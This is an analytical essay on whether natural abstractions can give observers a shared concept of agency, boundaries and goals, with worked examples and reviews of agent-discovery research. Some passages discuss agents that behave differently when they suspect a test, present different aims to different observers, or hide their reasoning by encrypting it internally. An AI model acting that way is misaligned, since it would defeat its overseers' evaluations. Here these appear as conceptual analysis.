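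Suppose a controller could be in either of two rooms, and its switch warms the air in one and cools it in the other. An ordinary thermostat succeeds only in the room it was built for. A learning controller tries the switch, reads the thermometer and reverses its rule if necessary, so it succeeds in both. In Flint's terms, one could add the switch's wiring to the variables and require success with either wiring. Learning would then be a way to handle a particularly demanding class of disturbances, those that change what the system's own actions do.

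That class is another choice. If it includes a room where the first wrong press burns the house down, even an excellent learner may fail. The controller also needs time to experiment, so a one-minute deadline might disqualify it even if it would pass with a day.

### What natural abstractions might supply

Natural abstractions could narrow the choice of targets. If only a small summary of an optimizer's influence reaches a distant place, the optimizer can't steer that place towards one exact arrangement of molecules. Its target has to be something the summary can affect, such as a temperature. But the target could still be 20°C, the greatest possible heat or the greatest possible cold. The score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* can start from a set of variables without a known goal. Natural abstractions could supply those variables, and a search could then find the goal over them that best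 predicts the system's behaviour.

Natural abstractions could also exclude some perturbations. If a room is summarized by its temperature, swapping two similar air molecules doesn't change the summary, but opening a window does. However, the summary doesn't determine whether a thermostat must withstand an open window, a power cut or a house fire. A list of what usually happens to rooms would include open windows but give little weight to rare events that might matter more.

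We could choose the time horizon by finding a period over which the summary stays the same. In the heated room, the latent between start and end settled on the thermostat's setting within two hours and stayed there until somebody turned the dial. Any horizon in that range gives the same latent, so observers needn't agree on an exact one. This argument depends on a clear gap between fast and slow changes, which not every system has.

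The most direct way to get a reference distribution from summaries is the principle of maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. Altair recommends it in *Draft introduction to optimization* for an observer who has some information about a system. If all we know is that the marble is in a lower slot half the time, each lower slot gets a probability of 1/8 and each upper slot 1/24. So the summary "lower or upper", together with its usual probabilities, gives the reference under which the marble's final position scored 1 bit. Physicists similarly assign probabilities to the molecular states of a gas from its energy and volume. The argument for using the principle here is that a distant observer has no information about the remaining details and so no reason to favour one over another.

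Deciding which facts the reference distribution should include is harder. Altair imagines probes that land on a fog-covered planet and roll to the bottoms of unseen craters. Their final positions would surprise someone who expects them to stay where they land, but not someone who knows about the craters. For a rocket that brings samples back to Earth, the reference could spread probability over all of the surrounding space, or only over orbits the rocket has enough fuel to reach. The rocket's score falls as the observer's knowledge increases.

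A rule that included every widely available summary would include the craters, since many instruments could detect them. It would also include the thermostat's setting, which anyone in the room can read from the dial. An observer who knows the setting and that the thermostat works already expects the room to reach 20°C, so the thermostat scores almost nothing. To give it any credit, the observer must leave out the thermostat while keeping the walls and the weather. Mediation and redundancy don't identify which of these to leave out.

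## Whether agents have observer-independent summaries

To work out what a room would do without its thermostat, an observer must already see the thermostat as a separate thing that does something, whereas measuring the temperature of a gas requires no such prior judgment. Gases are the strongest case for summaries that all observers share, so it matters how closely agents resemble gases.

The argument works for a gas because a gas has a huge number of similar parts with noise between them, and no part changes its behaviour when somebody measures it. In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's path. At that rate, an error of a nanometre grows to the width of a ball after about 26 collisions.

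Agents share these features only in part. A brain or a computer doesn't scramble its contents as a gas does, because memory exists to protect details from noise. A computer can store a photograph for years without losing a bit, so the information that lasts may be far more than a handful of numbers. People also respond to being observed. A driver slows down on seeing a speed camera, whereas a thermometer barely changes the temperature of a gas.

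Agents differ in how widely they copy the information that directs them. Flint compares a tree with a robot that moves a vase. The robot stores its goal in a few memory cells, and anyone who changed those cells could make it carry the vase somewhere else. Changing the shape of the tree's leaves would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once. *The ground of optimization* uses this comparison to show how easily one can give a system a new target, but the comparison also bears on redundancy, because an observer could read the tree's code from almost any cell but couldn't read the robot's goal from its wheels.

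### Reading a goal from separate acts

The robot's goal may still be redundant over time, because it influences one act after another. Suppose a bird is equally likely to prefer seeds or berries, and chooses its favourite four times in five. A single choice leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the preference, but eleven choices leave about 0.05 bits. If nothing else carries over from one choice to the next, two batches of eleven choices are independent given the preference, and either batch nearly determines it. The preference is then an approximate natural latent over the two batches, just as the setpoint was over two moments in the heated room.

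The same calculation applies to a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, so it shows that observers can agree on a lasting tendency, but not that the tendency is a goal. To call it a goal, they would also need to know something like whether the bird would take a different route to the berries if someone blocked the usual one.

Wentworth's summaries are also robust to small shifts of the boundary, such as from a driver's skin to the bodywork of the car. In the interview, Wentworth makes the stronger claim that an agent is itself an abstraction and that its boundary with its surroundings is the edge of that abstraction.

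However, he classes agency with mathematical abstractions such as information, not with physical ones such as water bottles, and he admits that his probabilistic framework doesn't handle mathematical abstractions, though he expects it to generalize. Until it does, the framework might identify the bird's preference as a summary of the bird, but it can't show that every observer would form the concept "agent".

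### Bacteria and markets

Wentworth came to these questions partly through the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists describe it as gathering information and making decisions, but their models contain only chemical reactions with some feedback, and biologists have no method for deriving the bacterium's goals from those reactions.

For example, the bacterium swims towards sugar. It is so small that its measurements of the sugar around it are very noisy, so it has to track the concentration over time. If the concentration is rising, it keeps swimming, and if it is falling, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. In Wentworth's account, a molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it senses sugar and loses them at a steady rate. If the sugar level stays constant, however high it is, the number of phosphate groups returns to its baseline. The molecule therefore records whether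 the sugar is increasing, not how much there is. This information is enough for a whole tray of bacteria to reach a sugar cube.

A tray of *E. coli* resembles a gas more than a single animal does. It contains many cells with nearly the same genes, and their random tumbles scramble their individual paths. An observer could learn the rule "keep going while the sugar increases" from any large group of cells. Given that rule and the sugar's location, two groups would be nearly independent, so different observers could plausibly settle on those two variables. But the rule is a simple mechanism of a kind already found in biologists' models. It predicts the cells' movements without mentioning a goal, so observers who agree on it could still disagree about whether the bacteria are trying to reach the sugar.

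Financial markets look like agents for a different reason. Extracting free money from them is very hard, and results called coherence theorems seem to imply that any system with this property maximizes some expected utility. Wentworth looked for the market's utility function and found a known result in economics that a market need not have one.

Wentworth's example is a market whose traders together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then exchange one for the other depends on their earlier trades, because trading changes who is rich. Wentworth gives no detailed figures, but suppose Ann always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, while Bob keeps one quarter of his in Apple and the rest in Google. When they hold 150 shares of each company between them, an Apple share costs one Google share if they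 are equally rich, but two Google shares if Ann has five sixths of the wealth.

The market's preferences depend on how its wealth is divided, not on its total holdings, which are the same in both cases. That division may change slowly enough to be an approximate natural latent between one day's trading and the next. Observers could therefore agree on a small, lasting summary of the market and still find no single goal in it.

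Wentworth concludes that the theorems wrongly ignore the path a system has taken, and that the mathematical idea of an agent needs revising. This argument relies on people's intuitions about which systems are agents as evidence, so the revised theory can't then confirm those intuitions.

### Whether learners would converge on agency

A more ambitious argument is that learners will arrive at agency if their tasks are varied enough. Ruthenis makes this argument in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, labels it speculative, and begins with a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids saws and monsters to reach a coin in randomly generated levels. Researchers who examined the trained network found interpretable features in only one layer, and these features located the objects that varied from level to level. They suggested that interpretable features arise only where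 training is diverse enough. The rules of the game never varied, and the researchers could not interpret the program's reasoning about them.

Ruthenis asks what would happen if the rules varied too. If a thousand programs were each trained on a different game, their tricks would have little in common, but they would all win. A single program that had to play every game could save memory by replacing the tricks with what they share, which is a way to find winning actions under any set of rules. Ruthenis identifies this general method with agency.

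Ruthenis uses a toy model from earlier work to show why variety matters. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits of optimization. All of them can go to tricks, or 100 can go to a search procedure that contributes 10 bits in every game, with the rest going to tricks. With five games, tricks alone supply 200 bits per game, while search plus tricks supplies 900/5 + 10 = 190. With a thousand games, tricks alone supply 1 bit per game, while search plus tricks supplies 10.9.

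If Ruthenis is right, agents should be common among systems trained on varied tasks, and anyone living among them would have reason to form the concept of an agent. But the argument assumes a score for each game. The thousand programs have "winning" in common only under those scores, and an observer who saw only their moves would have to work out the scores first. Ruthenis concedes that this use of "abstraction" stretches the term a bit. The CoinRun result suggests that a learner who had met few kinds of agent might never form the concept. Observers would then agree only if their experience were varied enough, which is an acceptable condition because it doesn't require them to share concepts.

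Even a natural concept may have no sharp boundary. AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked Wentworth about whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth replied that natural categories can overlap, and that a whale lies near the edge of both fish and mammals. Its shape fits better with fish, but descent became the more useful basis for classification for most purposes once biologists could read genes. Similarly, a thermostat might be a clear case of a device and a marginal case of an agent. If so, observers could share both concepts and still have no definite answer about whether a thermostat is an agent.

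### Which part is the optimizer

Observers who agree that a system contains an agent may disagree about where it is. The reader who asked Wentworth about a person pressing buttons according to the state of a rock thought the person was clearly the optimizer. But it seemed wrong to the reader to draw the boundary around the person alone, the rock, or the pair. Wentworth's proposal about optimization at a distance gives only necessary conditions, which don't include robustness to changes in the environment.

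To see why the omission matters, suppose the rock can show eight equally likely crack patterns, and the person lights a different lamp in another city for each. The lamps then carry 3 bits of information about the rock. If someone secretly swaps the wires of two lamps, a person who is merely following the rule will keep pressing the same buttons, while a person who wants a particular lamp lit for each pattern will change the rule after finding out. Before the swap, the same 3 bits reach the lamps in both cases, so the summary can't distinguish someone who steers the lamps from someone who passes on a message.

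Filan had earlier raised a similar puzzle about the liver. Someone working to make money would fail without a liver, so a measure that compares outcomes with and without a part might count the liver as optimizing the person's bank balance. Flint replies that the question of which part does the optimizing has no answer in general. It is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really makes a car move. Flint would drop the idea of an optimizer and ask only whether the whole system, here the person together with the economy, is an optimizing system.

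Information at a distance suggests a partial answer. Suppose a person is equally likely to have set out to get rich or to paint, and their bank balance later shows which goal they chose. The balance then carries one bit of information about the goal in their brain. A healthy liver is in much the same condition either way, so examining it reveals almost nothing about the balance beyond what follows from the person being alive. This difference distinguishes a part that selects the outcome from a part that keeps the system running.

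But the same bit might also be in a diary or a business plan, and few people would call either one the optimizer. In Flint's tree, nearly every cell carries the code that shapes the leaves, so the test picks out the whole tree. Flint similarly concludes that a tree doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

### Keys and dormant goals

Information can matter a great deal to an agent without being widely copied. Wentworth once conjectured that observing some number of bits lets a system perform at most that many additional bits of optimization. A counterexample uses a channel that can carry a million bits but delivers them only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A sender who guesses the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so the channel carries less than a billionth of a bit on average, while a sender who knows it controls all million bits. The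 last bit of the password adds the most, because someone who knows the other 49 gets through half the time, for an average of about 500,000 bits, and learning the fiftieth adds another 500,000.

The password exists in only two places, the lock and the sender's memory. A rule that kept only widely copied information would discard it, leaving a description in which two nearly identical senders have vastly different powers. An observer could still record what the sender achieved, since the messages may spread widely, but couldn't predict it. If the observer chose the lock and the sender's memory as the parts, the password would be an exact natural latent, but the observer would have little reason to choose those parts without already suspecting a password.

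People who discussed the example replied that the password is powerful only because somebody built the lock and the sender knows how the system works. Counting that knowledge makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't make the password easier for distant observers to find.

A goal may also be hard to find because it seldom affects anything. Suppose a night guard would save either the paintings or the archive if the museum caught fire, that the two priorities are equally likely, and that fires break out on one day in 10,000. A year has about a 3.6 per cent chance of including a fire, so a year of records leaves about 0.96 bits of uncertainty about the guard's priority (the redundancy error). Omitting the priority from the description causes a mediation error of only about 0.0013 bits between one year and the next, so an observer who wanted the smaller error would omit it. To reduce the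 redundancy error to 0.05 bits, each part of the record would have to cover about 82 years.

Observers can stage a fire instead of waiting for one, much as Kenton and colleagues would test a mouse by moving the cheese. They could also look for the priority inside the agent. Wentworth expects neural networks to contain recognizable natural abstractions, but he notes in the interview that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. He thinks selection for robust strategies makes this unlikely, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

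### Agents among the observers

A staged fire reveals the guard's priority only if the guard doesn't realize it is a test. Observers who rely on obvious drills may all agree on a summary that wrongly predicts what the guard will do in a real fire. They can improve the summary by adding a variable for whether the guard suspects a test, since "follows instructions during drills" may be a stable fact. But to learn what the guard does when it doesn't suspect a test, they need at least some observations that the guard can't recognize as tests.

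Agents can also show different things to different observers. Filan asked Wentworth about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that the summary depends on the direction, but added that a version of the theory that considers every direction at once would instead find the region over which each signal is shared. Similarly, a negotiator might tell one side that price matters most and the other that speed does. Each side could extract a consistent summary of the negotiator's aims, but neither summary would have to be true. If the two sides compared notes, they would discover the difference but not what the negotiator wants.

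The agent may itself be one of the observers. Wentworth and Lorell guarantee translation only between observers who make the same predictions about the parts. The guard already knows which things to save, so one year's records don't help the guard predict the next year's, and the natural latent for the guard is a constant. We could exclude the guard from the qualified observers, which seems fair for one guard, but this is harder when the question is whether people in general are agents, because every human observer is one of the people being judged.

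Telling an agent a prediction about its behavior can also make the prediction false. Suppose a shopper is told which of two shops people expect them to visit, and always goes to the other. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is an even chance of each. Everyone can agree on that forecast, but it may contain less information than they had before publishing it.

Influential agents can even make their own concepts natural, a point Wentworth accepted when a reader raised it. A border may begin as an arbitrary line on a map, but once fences, road signs and tax offices follow it, an observer can recover it from many separate places. Wentworth replied that the same can happen without agents. If only one tree survived the destruction of the Earth, much of its genetic sequence would predict nothing far from the tree. In a world with many related trees, the sequence they share is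 a good candidate for a natural abstraction.

The border is real even though people invented it, and two newcomers could discover it independently. But an agent with enough influence could help choose the variables that others use to judge it. If a large company persuaded a whole industry to record output in units that suited the company, the most widely copied description of the industry would use those units. Newcomers would agree on the units without sharing any concepts beforehand, and the company might look like a stronger optimizer in them than in the old ones.

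### The four commitments

Abel and colleagues hold that judging whether something is an agent requires commitments about its boundary, the source of its actions, its goal and its adaptation. Natural abstractions could help with each of these, but under different assumptions.

| Commitment | What natural abstractions could fix | Under what assumption | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A range of boundaries that all pass on the same summary | Influence crosses many noisy layers, and observers divide the world into the same parts | The exact edge, and whether a rock or a liver belongs inside it |
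| Source of action | Some of the variables a causal model should include, and which parts carry the information that selects the outcome | That information is copied widely enough for observers to find it | How far back to trace the causes, and whether a part steers or only transmits |
| Goal | A lasting tendency, and the variables it concerns | The tendency shows often and doesn't depend on who is watching | Whether the tendency is a goal, and what counts as success |
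| Adaptivity | A lasting rule that connects changes in the surroundings to the system's acts | The rule changes much more slowly than the acts do | Which changes count as adaptation, and how many the system must handle |

The assumption about adaptivity is reasonable for *E. coli*, which can stop and tumble within seconds while its genes change over generations, so observers could agree about which is the behaviour and which is the rule. The two are harder to separate in a person who learns something from every act.

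### Finding agents in unlabelled data

Several recent projects try to find objects or agents in data without knowing in advance which variables belong together. They give some idea of how much of the frame a method can recover and how much its designers still have to supply.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, present an algorithm that finds the boundaries of objects by detecting Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside of a thing statistically independent of the outside once an observer knows their values. The algorithm labels each small element of a system as object, boundary or environment. These labels can change as the system moves, but an element can't pass from object to environment without first belonging to the boundary. Letting the labels change helps with things like flames, which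 have no fixed material and so can't be tracked by following one set of particles.

Beck and Ramstead tested the new algorithm on a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide. An older method with fixed labels always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. In its second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the cradle both ways, as a pendulum or as two interacting groups. However, the result weakens the case for a unique boundary, because the same rule gave two different answers for a simple system.

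In another test they simulated 200 flames travelling along a fuse, with readings at 200 places and 800 moments. The best solutions labelled the flame as the object and the zones in front of it and behind it as its boundary. In some runs the object was the burnt part of the fuse instead, but these solutions fitted the data less well. Even in the best solutions, the variable that tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, while the object's variable tracked the release of heat. In a simulated cell, the algorithm could use up to 11 objects and found five, including a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Some of these seem to be stages of one part, not separate parts.

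Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that a system has exponentially many possible boundaries and that choosing among them needs a further principle. Their statistical score favours simple explanations of the data, so the choice depends partly on description length. The method also does not test for goals, since it counts a flame or a pendulum as an object just as it would an animal.

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, applies the idea of a blanket to agents, using a program that groups unlabelled time series by how much information they share. The program then tests whether each group is nearly independent of the rest given its inputs and outputs. If the test fails, it repeats the grouping with fewer groups. The data came from simple simulated controllers in a shared environment. The program quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources, and it tended to misclassify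 variables that rarely changed.

It also counted separate solar panels as a single agent if they all responded to sunlight in the same way. Repetition across the panels makes their shared rule easy to recover, but here it hides how many panels there are. A method can therefore find a good summary of a group without distinguishing its members. Zarncke proposes to infer each agent's goals from its inputs and actions, but hasn't yet implemented this step.

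Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, start the observer with a model of agency taken from a program that has already learned its own task. They trained one program to collect three pieces of food on a 15 × 15 grid, earning 1 point for each piece and losing 0.01 for each step. They trained another to reach the lower-left edge for 1 point, with the same penalty per step. An observing system that began with the first program's settings then watched the second program and a decoy that moved at random.

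At each moment, the observing system works out what an agent would expect each possible action to achieve and how much the agent would value the result. It uses these estimates to predict what will happen next, then adjusts its settings to reduce the error. Penalties discourage it from moving far from the original program or spreading its prediction evenly over all the actions. After 35 episodes, it played the edge game itself. Over five runs, its scores were far better than a random walk's and came close to those of the program it had watched.

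Kuhn and colleagues infer that the system must have distinguished the agent from the decoy. That is reasonable, but the decoy was a random walk, and anything that moved predictably would stand out from it. A decoy machine that followed a fixed route would test whether the system recognizes agents or only regular movement.

Their approach also makes recognition depend on the observer's history, since the system looks for things it can predict by varying its own way of acting. Two observers trained on different tasks might recognize different agents, or recognize the same agent and attribute different values to it. Kuhn and colleagues chose a starting program with the same structure as the one it watched, and they haven't tested how performance changes as the two programs become less alike.
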